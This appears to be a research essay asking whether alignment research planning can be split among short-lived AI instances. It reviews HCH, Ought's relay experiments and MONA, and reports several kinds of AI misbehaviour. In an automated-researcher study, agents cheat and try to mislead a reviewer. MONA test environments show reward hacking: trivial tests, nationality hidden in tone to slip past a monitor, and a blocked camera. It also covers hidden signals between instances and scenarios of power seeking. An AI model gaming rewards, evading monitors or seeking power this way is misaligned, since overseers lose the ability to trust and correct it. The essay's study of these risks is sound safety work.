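The proof arrived about 88 hours after the first agents started. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, the length of a short book, so they did a lot of work between messages.

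OpenAI has not said how the agents within a group divided the work. One agent may have planned for the rest, or each may have chosen its own tasks after reading the others' messages. It is also unclear how long a single agent ran and what it could remember. All the agents ran on the same internal model, which OpenAI updated along the way, so the result doesn't show whether weaker workers would have been enough.

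It is also unclear how much the human decisions mattered. Moving the agents to Navier–Stokes after the easier problem was solved looks like good judgement about which question to pursue. But the agents might have solved Navier–Stokes anyway, and nobody has published a run without the intervention.

### Known splits and new ones

Whether a task divides naturally can matter more than the strength of either model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* compared single agents with teams that had the same computing budget. In financial analysis, where one worker can follow regulatory news while another reads company filings, a planner with workers scored 81 percent higher than a single agent. On Minecraft tasks, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted it. A team split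 recipe research, inventory checks and crafting among separate agents, and used much of its budget on messages.

A good planner would have left that task whole. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of judgement by having models choose among four planning methods, such as following a fixed plan or searching through alternatives. Software then passed the task to a program built for the chosen method. This largely stopped agents from straying from their plans, but the models still did not reliably choose the best method for the task.

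Planners also have to decide what to tell each worker. *AOrchestra* (2026) kept the workers and tools the same and changed only the background information the workers received. On tasks of medium difficulty, workers succeeded 81 percent of the time with no background, 78 percent with everything the planner knew, and 89 percent with only what the planner selected. On the hardest tasks, the success rate was 75 percent in all three cases.

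When it's already known how to split the task, the planner needs little ability. The workers need it if the pieces are hard, as in the questions Wu and colleagues used. If each piece is as easy as a single move in the Towers of Hanoi, neither the planner nor the workers need much. The planner's ability matters more when the plan has to change as results come in. Even on the desktop tasks, though, better workers helped about as much as a better planner.

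These experiments didn't test the hardest cases that premise 1 is about. Each task came with a question and a definition of success, and none clearly required the planner to find a new way of representing the problem, as the chessboard puzzle does. The planner's ability probably matters more in such cases, but no experiment has measured how much more.

A capable planner also need not be long-lived. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, the planner was a series of separate calls to Opus 4.6. To revise the plan, each call received the original instruction, the current plan and the latest results, and returned a list of changes. The plan persisted from one call to the next in a form that a person could read.

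## Does someone have to hold the whole problem in mind throughout?

Separate short calls to one model were enough to plan desktop tasks. But those tasks are too small to settle premise 2, which says that planning research can't be divided into pieces that short-lived instances could do. A research project can last years, and whoever plans it may need to remember why it took the direction it did.

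### Delegating the plan as well as the work

The most ambitious case for dividing up the planning is a thought experiment. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (2018) imagines that Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Each copy thinks for a short time, hands out subquestions and combines the answers. The process is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

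Christiano offered HCH as a precise definition of a person's considered judgement, and did not know whether practical approximations of it would be as capable as the AI systems inside them. The tree of copies also helps only if the questions get smaller on the way down. If a copy of Hugh passes its question on unchanged, the next copy does the same, and the question is passed on forever without anyone working on it.

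Planning can also be delegated down the tree. In Ought's version, a person facing a hard problem can first ask, "What approach should we take?" and then ask separately what happens when someone carries out that approach. Anyone who doesn't know how to choose an approach can ask about that too.

The flattery study makes a small example. Suppose every instance runs for only a few minutes.

1. Instance A receives the question of whether the last stage of training made the chatbot flatter people more. It asks B how to find out.
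2. B asks C for something to measure. C suggests counting how often the chatbot drops a correct answer when the user objects.
3. B asks D what else, apart from flattery, could raise that count. D replies that the chatbot may have become readier to rethink its answers.
4. B asks E how to tell the two explanations apart. E suggests objecting to wrong answers as well.
5. B returns a plan that includes both kinds of objection. A sends the plan to F, which divides the work among more instances and returns the rates.
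6. A compares the rates and answers the original question.

A did not work out the plan, and D did not need to know why anyone was asking. In the original study, the group noticed the missing test only after the first results came in, whereas here D supplies the reason for it beforehand. But this works only because B thought to ask. B might ask by habit, since "what else could explain this?" is a good question about any measurement. All six instances could miss a flaw that no routine question reveals.

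A reader asked Christiano what a ten-level tree of people could achieve if each person had one day and could ask the level below ten questions. Christiano guessed that it could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, or somewhere near it, if people could also pass each other references to long documents. He said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree has 1,111,111,111 people, who together think for about three million years, but no chain of questions is more than ten people long.

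The reader replied that a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day in the tree would look like. Christiano did not answer. Some understanding seems to take time to build up in one head, however much labour is available. Ought had a similar worry about problems from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A newcomer with 15 minutes lacks the concepts and rules of thumb that people build up by working through the earlier chapters, and Ought wasn't sure what could replace them.

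Language models are better placed than Hugh's copies because they start out knowing calculus. The worry applies to them mainly when a project develops concepts that were not in their training data, as Garrabrant's search for logical induction did.

### What gets lost between the pieces

John Wentworth argued against splitting problems in a 2022 piece that is, by its own account, intentionally one-sided and harsher than Wentworth's considered opinion. Its main evidence is ordinary companies. Wentworth argues that most employees mean well, but their organisations still work badly because coordination is hard, and larger ones tend to work worse. Wentworth adds that expertise is hard to split between two people. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law, but Wentworth would expect a better contract from an owner who is also an expert in the law.

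Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, such as work on production lines. But a plan to solve alignment by splitting it up has to split every subproblem too, and a single subproblem that nobody can split may make the whole plan fail.

A tree can be unreliable even if each instance rarely makes mistakes. Suppose each instance makes a mistake 1 percent of the time, asks ten subquestions, and gives a wrong answer if any of the ten answers is wrong. A tree with two levels is right 90 percent of the time, one with three levels 33 percent, and one with four levels about one time in 70,000. Real trees would be more reliable, since instances can check each other and many mistakes don't matter. But checking is little help in catching a mistake that every copy of a model tends to make.

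Large trees may also spread bad arguments. Wentworth imagines an instance far down the tree that ignores its own question and instead sends an urgent message to whoever is at the top. If the instances above it pass on whatever they find most convincing, the message can rise whether or not it is true, even if no instance has bad intentions.

An engineer who had worked on design teams added an objection. Ten people can design a more complex device than any one of them could alone, but in the engineer's experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until their understanding largely overlaps. This is because "all abstractions are leaky", meaning that any simple description of a part leaves out details that will matter to someone else. Sometimes the best fix for a laser problem was to change an algorithm, and a problem with a chip might show that the team had misunderstood what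 the users needed. The engineer thought that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would fail completely.

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI alignment, replied that copies of one mind differ from employees because they would share the same interests, and economists attribute most organisational inefficiency to people's differing interests. Wentworth answered that information is a problem even among people who want the same thing. Wentworth had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who mostly weren't competing for credit but still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

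Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed with Wei Dai and added that a company has to train a thousand people if it wants a thousand employees to follow an elaborate procedure for sharing information. An AI laboratory only has to work out the procedure once, because every instance of a model can follow the same instructions. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if so much depended on such procedures, researchers should already be testing them on people.

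These replies deal with politics and the cost of training, but they don't fully answer the engineer's objection. Even if the workers were ten identical and perfectly loyal copies, the one with the laser still wouldn't know about the algorithm.

However, the engineer objects to workers who see too little, and a short-lived worker could still see the whole problem. In HCH and Ought's tree of isolated workspaces, each participant both has little time and sees only a fragment of the problem. But a language model can read a few hundred pages in about a minute, so a laboratory could give every instance the whole project record and still shut it down after an hour. The laser instance would then know about the algorithm, if someone had written it down. Such a system would give up the safety that comes from keeping each worker ignorant of the wider project.

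### Ten minutes each

Ought tested something close to this with people in late 2018. It recruited 103 programmers to solve problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some code. Each person worked for ten minutes, then handed the code and a document of notes to someone new to the problem. Everyone could read everything, so the experiment limited people's time but not the information they could see.

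The players started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. The longest chain had 41 players and failed because of a mistake in one line of code. Nobody could understand enough of the program in ten minutes to find the mistake.

Ought warned that this was not a rigorous comparison with people working alone. The players were new to the format and might have learned to divide the problems better with practice. They also split their 48 hours across many problems, averaging about seven ten-minute turns, or 72 minutes, on each. Ought estimated that one person would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem, so many chains probably ended before a single person would have finished.

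A participant gave Wentworth a bleaker account, in which the notes were mostly useless and eventually one person would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Only four problems were solved, so this can have happened in at most four chains. Ought reports that on at least one problem, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

Another player described why some turns went well. On one problem, the next step in the notes was to write a fast test for prime numbers, which someone could do in ten minutes without understanding the rest. On other problems, the player found ten pages of failed attempts and spent the whole turn reading. Some groups noticed this problem and suggested that certain players should only tidy the notes.

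Because catching up takes time, a slightly longer turn could make a large difference. If reading the notes takes eight minutes, a ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for work and a 30-minute turn leaves 22, so tripling the turn gives 11 times as much time for work. Shah predicted before the experiment that ten minutes would be nearly impossible for a hard problem, and later thought half an hour would have been much more promising.

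Fast reading should give AI workers an advantage here, because an instance that reads ten pages in seconds uses almost none of its turn doing so. But it still loses whatever its predecessor understood and did not write down. The relay therefore shows fairly well what happens when notes are poor, but it gives a bad estimate of how much time AI workers would waste.

People who have enough time can still fail if they must follow a fixed plan. In "No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough" (2017), Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine followed 22 online workers in six teams building web applications. Each team had a workflow that divided the project into steps in advance. The workflows helped people coordinate but often prevented the teams from changing course when the plan stopped making sense. The researchers concluded that complex work may be beyond any system whose plan can't change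 during the work.

This counts against planning once and then handing out the pieces, but not against short-lived planners that revise the plan as results arrive. In another study the same year, members of the same research group let online teams change their roles and tasks, and the teams completed open-ended projects such as designing a card game. But each team had a leader who stayed for the whole project, so the study doesn't show whether a series of temporary leaders could have done the same.

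### A fresh session for every experiment

The most direct test with AI is described in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which agents running Claude Opus 4.8 began a new session for every experiment. The agents tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

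Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each session, an agent read a literature survey, a leaderboard and a forum where all five posted their results and code. It then ranked a few ideas and wrote a short paper on the best one before testing it. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the score. The next session started with an empty context. The agent could learn about its earlier sessions only from the shared material and a memory file that listed what it had tried and how well it had worked.

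The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour a method closed, across three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 10 percent on another would score 30, compared with 50 under an ordinary average, and a method that failed to improve one of the benchmarks would score zero.

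The best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap for flattery to 96 percent for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a measure of success). For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

So a series of short sessions can carry out a research project of this kind. Each session had to interpret earlier results and decide what to try next, not just execute someone else's plan. Agents do this kind of integration badly on open-ended questions, where they have often failed to change their approach. The sessions probably did better because they got a score after every attempt, which showed them at once which ideas to drop. People had already chosen the behaviours and built the benchmarks, so the sessions did little of the framing.

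Chen and colleagues compared the agents with people by collecting 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the researchers 20 percent, but the first figure averages the best results of several runs and the second averages all the human ideas. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human idea, and both were versions of the same approach, which trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gave without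 pressure. The agents' advantage may have come mostly from being able to make repeated attempts.

In a second comparison, more relevant to planning, Chen and colleagues gave 30 new runs a human idea as a starting point and let another 30 choose their own. The two groups did about equally well on these problems, possibly because both could read the same literature and abandon a bad start within hours.

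### What the memory contributed

It is unclear how much the agents' memory helped, because the best score in a run rises with the number of attempts even if the agents learn nothing. They seem to have learned something, since later methods generally scored higher than earlier ones. But they reached about 80 percent of their final score in the first quarter of a run, so most of the gain needed only hours of accumulated experience, not the months or years that a hard problem in alignment might take.

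Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and repeated the work on flattery. After 150 methods, the best scores were:

| What the agents had | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Forum, literature survey and internet | 23.3% |
| No forum | 17.1% |
| No internet, but the survey | 29.4% |
| Neither internet nor survey | 20.7% |

Removing the forum appears to lower the score by six points, but removing the internet appears to raise it by the same amount. The second result is hard to believe and suggests that much of the difference is luck. Each setup ran only once, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same setup differ by more than these gaps.

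The experiment removed the forum but not the memory file, so each agent could still read its own history. It therefore tested whether agents benefit from each other's results, not whether they need their own. The obvious next experiment would compare agents with a full memory file, only a list of scores, or no record at all. If the list of scores were enough, the project would need very little continuity. If agents did much better with long notes about why things had failed, that would support the idea that a planner needs accumulated understanding.

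Memory can also narrow a search. In an experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave teams of five agents no human idea, one shared idea or five different ideas. They scored the variety of recent methods from 0 (all in one family) to 3 (spread evenly over eight families). Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 and teams with one shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams ended near 0.4.

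A long-lived human planner might have noticed that everyone was now doing the same thing. A simple rule can partly replace that judgement. In two more runs, Chen and colleagues had a separate model reject any proposal it judged too predictable. The best score rose from 23 to 34 percent on flattery and stayed at 41 percent on power seeking. In simulated conversations, the flattery method then did worse but the power-seeking one did much better, so pushing for novelty did not always help.

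These results weaken premise 2 but don't refute it. For problems with a quick and reliable score, no single instance has to stay with the project. Each decision may still need an instance with a broad view of the work so far, but it can be a different instance each time. This hasn't been tested on problems without a score or on problems that need new concepts.

### Is the memory file the long-lived planner?

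Barnett and Gillen would reply that the agents in this study were not really short-lived, because memory can carry a plan from one run to the next. The projects lasted up to two days, or a week in larger experiments with the same kind of loop.

A memory file can carry a plan by listing results, from which each session draws its own conclusions, or by giving instructions such as "try the steering method next, and if it works, combine it with the first one". With instructions, a session can carry out a plan it did not make and may not fully understand. In both cases the file does nothing until a model reads it, so the long-lived planner is the model and the file together. The file provides continuity, and the model provides judgement and any goals that came from its training.

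A laboratory could test whether the plan is mostly in the file or in the model by changing one and keeping the other. It could give the file to a different company's model, and if that model continued in the same direction, the plan would mostly be in the file. It could also restart the same model with an empty file. The plan would mostly be in the model if it soon arrived at the same approach, which seems likely for some problems. On the flattery problem, 98 percent of the agents' methods used the same published technique. Wiping the file every night might change the research little, because the model and the literature would stay the same.

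Wiping the file therefore isn't a reliable way to prevent a long-term plan. But a file does have advantages over a human researcher's memory, which nobody can read or edit. Operators can read the file, compare today's version with yesterday's, and restore an old copy. They can also experiment on it. If the file records that a certain method failed, they could run the next session 20 times with that line and 20 times without it, and see how often the decision changes.

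The contrast with a long-running AI agent is smaller, because that agent's working context is also text. The practical difference is that an agent working for several days can produce far more text than anyone will read, whereas operators can limit the memory file shared by short sessions to two pages. Anything left out of the file is lost to later sessions as well as to readers, so a plan that depends on remembering something has to appear there in some form.

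An agent that knows someone will read its notes can write them to suit that reader, so people may not recognise a problem from the notes. Chen and colleagues had a monitor check the full records of the work, including the agents' reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of these agents had only resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the reviewer. One of the eight recognised that its training data copied a forbidden benchmark and planned to defend it as a generic pattern. A person who read only its written proposal might have found nothing wrong. The plan was visible in the agent's reasoning, but a future model may reveal less there.

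Instances of one model also share their training, so a phrase that looks harmless to a person could mean something more specific to the next instance. Short messages leave less room for hidden meanings, which is one reason Ought saw a long-term security advantage in limiting questions and answers to a sentence or two. A laboratory could also have a different model paraphrase the file between sessions. That would probably remove most hidden meanings, but also some of the detail that makes the notes useful.

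A file is easiest to inspect when it holds facts and scores, which the agents in this study also needed most. If harder research depends on understanding that nobody can write down, a laboratory will be tempted to train the model on the project's records instead. The memory would then be in the model's parameters, where operators could no longer read it line by line or delete the parts they didn't like.

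## Does the planner keep the danger as well as the difficulty?

Even if framing is the hardest part of research, and doing it well means following the whole project, it doesn't follow that the planner is dangerous. Chess programs plan far better than people do and threaten nobody. The objection therefore also depends on premise 3, that a research planner needs the autonomy that makes an AI dangerous. People who raise the objection usually take this premise for granted, although researchers disagree sharply about it.

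### When the plan itself is dangerous

In online discussions in September 2021, Richard Ngo suggested to Yudkowsky that AI might become very good at alignment research before it became good at seeking power. One of Ngo's examples, which resembles a short-lived worker, is an AI trained on experiments that last hours or days. It loses track of what it is doing when it runs for a month, because nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory.

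Yudkowsky considered such limits an obvious precaution, but not enough to make powerful AI safe, even combined with other precautions. They can also restrict a model less than they appear to. He recalled developers who trained a language model on passages of a few hundred tokens and then found that it could handle about 4,000.

Their deeper disagreement was about where the danger lies. Yudkowsky urged Ngo to think about the work rather than how the AI does it. Nate Soares, who moderated, gave the example of a start-up plan that would succeed almost every time anyone tried it. Such a plan would need ways to analyse competitors, put pressure on their weak points and recover from setbacks. It would be powerful no matter who wrote it or carried it out, and similar methods could serve a very different aim. It would also tend to overcome obstacles, which could include people trying to change its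 direction.

On this view, an AI that never acts is only a little safer. Ngo proposed a planner that solves hypothetical problems and has no goals in the real world. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer, but thought it "only one line of outer shell command away" from something dangerous, because anyone could give it the real situation as its next hypothetical. He compared it to a system built to drive red cars very well, which would also be able to drive blue cars even if nobody had trained it on them.

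Asking only for short, general advice doesn't help either. Yudkowsky joked about a perfectly safe program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" Finding that advice took no work, which makes it both safe and useless. A plan is worth having if people couldn't have found it themselves, and an AI that can find such a plan must understand a lot about how actions lead to results.

Yudkowsky thought some kinds of research were riskier than others. A computer-checked proof was the most promising case, because finding one might not require much understanding of the world. Analysing data from a particle collider that the AI neither built nor ran would be riskier. Designing experiments would be riskier still, because the AI has to search for a set-up whose results will distinguish one hypothesis from another, which means searching for actions with particular effects.

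That search is a large part of framing. In the flattery study, someone would use it to come up with the idea of objecting to the chatbot's wrong answers. So if Yudkowsky is right, a planner uses more of the dangerous kind of ability than a worker that collects 500 questions, which gives premise 3 some support.

Ngo replied that an AI can have a little of this ability without having a lot, and that good science needs much less of it than running a company. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the abilities needed to do it at all. A reader of the discussion pointed out that a Pac-Man program also chooses actions for their effects, yet even a perfect one would be harmless.

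The reader's example shows that a plan's scope matters. The plan for the flattery study covers a few thousand chatbot conversations. Yudkowsky was considering plans to stop everyone on Earth from building a dangerous AI, and used self-replicating nanotechnology as an example of the power required. The argument is much more convincing at that scale. Yudkowsky also considered it dangerous to have an AI solve alignment, because the AI would have to write code for other AIs and understand human psychology in great detail. But a laboratory could want help with many smaller projects first.

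### An agent made of short-lived instances

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), Veedrac makes a similar argument through a story about a language model with no goals, no memory and only about ten seconds of coherent thought at a time. A user asks it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a script of a few lines that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts a separate instance to write a program for each, and runs the programs.

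Veedrac then imagines the user running the script. It might simply crash, but one instance might notice that the programs are badly coordinated and add a way to keep track of time. Others might add error handling, spread the programs across a computing cluster and start a database of results. The best-organised branch shuts down the rest. By then the system pursues paperclips relentlessly, although the model still has no goals of its own. In Veedrac's metaphor, the tiger is the model's skill at finding effective answers, and an agent is only the means by which that skill does harm.

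Every instance in this story is short-lived, and all the continuity comes from the programs and the database. Today's research agents work in a similar way. The story shows fairly well that an operator cannot conclude that a system is harmless just because each call to the model is harmless.

The outcome depends heavily on permissions, though, because someone has to run unrestricted code on a machine connected to both the internet and a cluster. In the story's actual ending, the user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac accepts that declining is easier when no agent is pushing the user to run it, but answers that advice can be dangerous too. For example, a model that only helps people build better computers may make it easier for someone else to build a dangerous AI. That problem is real, but it would exist even if a person had made the discovery, so it is a reason to be careful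 with powerful technology in general and has little bearing on who should plan the research.

Neither argument quite supports premise 3, because Yudkowsky and Veedrac argue that a plan can be dangerous even if its author has no autonomy. If they are right, the laboratory is worse off than the objection implies, because replacing the long-lived planner with a series of short-lived ones would not remove the danger.

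An AI planner can also cause harm without direct access to the world, because it can act through the tasks it hands out. Each task can look harmless even when the combined result is harmful.

### A long project without a long-term goal

Carlsmith replies that an AI can make long-term plans without having long-term goals. In the billion-dollar example, a person rewards the AI for each suggestion as it comes. If the person can recognise promising, legal and ethical suggestions, even ones they couldn't have come up with, the AI's best way to earn its next reward is to make suggestions of that kind.

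Here is a made-up example of why it matters that the AI pursues only the next reward. Suppose it makes one suggestion a month, which the person scores out of 10. In January it could propose hiring a good sales manager, which would score 8, or ask to run the company's bank accounts, which the person would allow but score only 3. Control of the accounts would let the AI secure a 10 every month afterwards.

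An AI that wants the highest total for the year will ask for the accounts, because that scores 3 + 11 × 10 = 113, while proposing the sales manager scores 12 × 8 = 96. An AI that wants the highest score in January will propose the sales manager. It has no reason to seek power that would raise its score only from February, even if it understands how to get that power. Carlsmith suggests thinking of such an AI as a succession of agents, each with its own brief aim. The example also assumes that the AI isn't powerful enough to seize control of its rewards.

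Carlsmith concedes four worries about this:

- The tasks that matter most for safety may be so hard that people can't even recognise a good step.
- Developers may be unable to produce an AI with only short-term goals, because they have too little control over what goals training creates.
- Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term planner into a dangerous long-term one.
- The approach may not compete with simply training AI to pursue long-term results.

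On the first, Carlsmith notes that even bad supervision may fail in a relatively mild way. If the AI can persuade people to reward plans that don't work, it will produce plans that only look good, and it has no reason to produce plans for taking power. That would still be a problem for a laboratory relying on the research, since AI agents already produce plenty of reports that look better than they are, but it is a different danger from the one in premise 3.

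Yudkowsky raised the third worry with his remark about a line of shell command. Carlsmith answers that the wrong command can make many things dangerous, and that something with a dangerous use does not have all the problems of something that already has a dangerous aim. This seems right to me about accidents, but a laboratory would still have to guard such a planner against misuse and theft.

### Training on approval instead of results

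*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) turned a similar idea into a training method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its rewards over a whole task, so it can learn to accept a low reward now to set up high ones later. MONA trains each step only on that step's own reward. To keep the agent from being short-sighted, this reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Because the foresight comes from the overseer, the agent gains nothing from schemes that the overseer doesn't see the point of.

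The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward for unwanted behaviour through two or more steps that achieve nothing on their own. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three small environments.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. Its measured reward rose while its code did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. (The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the starting point was artificial.)

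In the second, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an otherwise identical English applicant's with more doubt, then used the difference to decide. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The model trained with MONA did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

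The third was a simple grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in. Ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera and then pushed in both boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results for a neural network, using data that Farquhar and colleagues released. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5 percent of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent.

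In each comparison, the two agents had tasks of the same length and received the same feedback on each step. The model learned to cheat even on the loan task, which took only two steps. Changing how rewards from later steps influenced earlier ones prevented the cheating. The method does not require an agent to stop after a short time, so a planner trained this way could in principle work on a project for months.

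### What a planner can learn from fixed workers

Another experiment on the loan task more closely resembles the relation between a planner and its workers. Farquhar and colleagues trained only the model that rewrites the applications. A second model, kept frozen, made the decisions, and the approval the first model received depended on how those decisions turned out. The rewriting model learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen model took nationality into account without being told to.

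Companies train some planners in much the same way, rewarding the planner for the success of the whole task while the workers stay fixed. The loan experiment shows that a model can learn to word its messages so that fixed workers produce the results it is rewarded for, even when its training covers only one step. That is better evidence for premise 3 than the thought experiments are. But it is evidence about planners that developers train on results, and MONA avoids that kind of training.

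With MONA, a research planner could still read the results of every experiment before proposing the next one, but the reward for a proposal could not depend on that experiment's result. During training, the overseer could take a long time to judge each proposal, and Farquhar and colleagues mention prediction markets and whole research projects as possible ways to reach a judgement.

### The cost in performance

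Almost by definition, an agent trained with MONA gets less measured reward than one trained on results. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty learning to play it. If the best ways to frame a research problem also look like mistakes to everyone else at first, a planner trained on approval will miss them.

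The loss depends entirely on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues prove that there is no loss when approval is perfect. They also prove that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each possible step, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, whereas an agent trained to imitate the expert could at best match it. So approval doesn't limit the planner to human ability, but it does limit the planner to what the overseer can foresee.

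*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition for rewarding individual steps. If a worse action earns more reward than the best one, an AI that maximises reward will choose the worse action, and if the two earn the same, it may choose either. Scoring a step only by the latest result can lead to this error. Suppose eight experiments have favoured one method and a ninth favours its rival. An overseer who sees only the ninth will approve a switch that the full record doesn't justify. The overseer of a research planner therefore needs to know the project's history almost as well as the planner does. Whether people can judge a plan that well is a question for premise 4.

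Heath replaced perfect approval in the camera task with approval that a model had learned from examples. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Training lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so the agent may not have had time to learn. The result reflects how early this research is more than how much MONA would reduce performance.

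Another limit is that MONA doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, and a ten-page research plan can be a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that none could do unacceptable damage by itself, which could severely restrict a very capable AI. MONA also removes only a reason to scheme that training would otherwise supply, so an AI that already had a long-term goal might keep it. The method can produce far-sighted behaviour without far-sighted rewards, but nobody has yet used it to train a research planner. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems, for which they think better monitoring is the first thing to try.

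### Planning as a bounded service

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that even superintelligent systems could safely provide design and planning as a service. A large design job consists of separate subtasks, and in Drexler's view these don't need an agent. The system can present several options with their projected costs, benefits and risks, and let people decide.

Whether an AI planner learns to manipulate people depends largely on what developers optimise its advice for. Suppose plan A works 60 percent of the time and plan B works 80 percent of the time, but people accept A 90 percent of the time and B only 50 percent. If developers reward the AI for overall successes, it should offer A, which succeeds in 54 percent of cases, against 40 percent for B. But it would do even better by learning to talk people into B, since raising B's acceptance to 90 percent would raise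 its success rate to 72 percent. If developers instead reward the AI for how well its advice works when someone follows it, it should offer B, and it gains nothing by persuading people to accept it. Drexler uses this distinction to argue that excellent advice need not be manipulative.

This is hard to combine with MONA. Developers would most naturally look at the results to learn how well advice works when people follow it, but in the loan experiment, approval based on results brought the cheating back. Approval given in advance avoids that problem but rewards a planner for sounding convincing. Developers could use a separate model to predict the results, though the planner might then learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

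Drexler also acknowledged that competition may favour AI that produces appealing but harmful messages, that services reduce the control problem without solving it, and that the conditions for preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging need more study. The last point is close to Ngo's worry about the overseer that would have to combine the services.

### What framing requires

Four properties would make a planner more dangerous, and framing doesn't need all of them:

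| Property | Does framing require it? | Why planners tend to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term goals | No, although the planner has to predict long-term effects | Developers want the whole project to succeed and may train for that |
| Persistent memory | In part: on a long project, the planner needs a record of earlier work | Letting an AI keep its own notes is easier than maintaining a record that people control |
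| Power to act | No, because a frame or a plan is only text | It is faster if the planner can start workers and spend money itself |
| Influence over what gets asked | Yes | Deciding what to ask is what framing consists of |

Of the three senses of "long-lived", only memory is even partly required of a planner. A planner could keep track of a project through files, make a proposal and then end, and someone else could decide whether to carry it out.

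A laboratory cannot remove the planner's influence over which questions get asked without taking the planning away from it. This influence is easy to underestimate because omitted questions leave no trace. If the group in the flattery study had never thought of objecting to wrong answers, its report would still have looked complete. In alignment research, some of the unasked questions may concern the planner's own model. A planner that flatters people might define flattery in a way that excludes its own behaviour, without intending to hide anything.

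The harm a planner could do depends on its goals. A planner without a bad goal still introduces blind spots and mistakes, as a human planner does. A planner whose only goal is approval may choose easy questions with impressive answers, which could ruin a research programme but would not be a deliberate plan. A planner with a long-term goal of its own could spend months steering the research away from whatever might expose or change that goal, using tasks that were individually reasonable. Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a claim about what framing requires. A weaker version is plausible, in which framing gives the planner influence that would be dangerous if it also had a long-term goal, and ordinary commercial pressure makes such goals more likely.

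Yudkowsky would probably add a fifth property, the ability to plan well, which framing requires. But the planner and its workers often run on the same model. When they do, the workers also have that ability, along with any goal that training produced, so the ability isn't a reason to place all of the danger in the planner.

### A simple way to divide the risk

A formula can show why it matters how much of the danger sits in each place. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let *f* be the share of the total risk that comes from the workers, and suppose that giving them short lives divides that part by *k*. The planner's share doesn't change, so the risk that remains is

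(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*

Suppose short lives make the workers ten times safer. If the workers account for 20 percent of the total risk, 82 percent of it remains. If they account for 80 percent, 28 percent remains. Short lives would halve the total risk only if the workers accounted for at least 56 percent of it.

Making the workers even safer has little effect when most of the risk is in the planner. With *f* at 20 percent, workers a hundred times safer would leave 80.2 percent of the risk, and perfectly safe ones would leave 80 percent. Amdahl's law describes the same pattern in computing, where speeding up one part of a program can't save more time than that part was taking.

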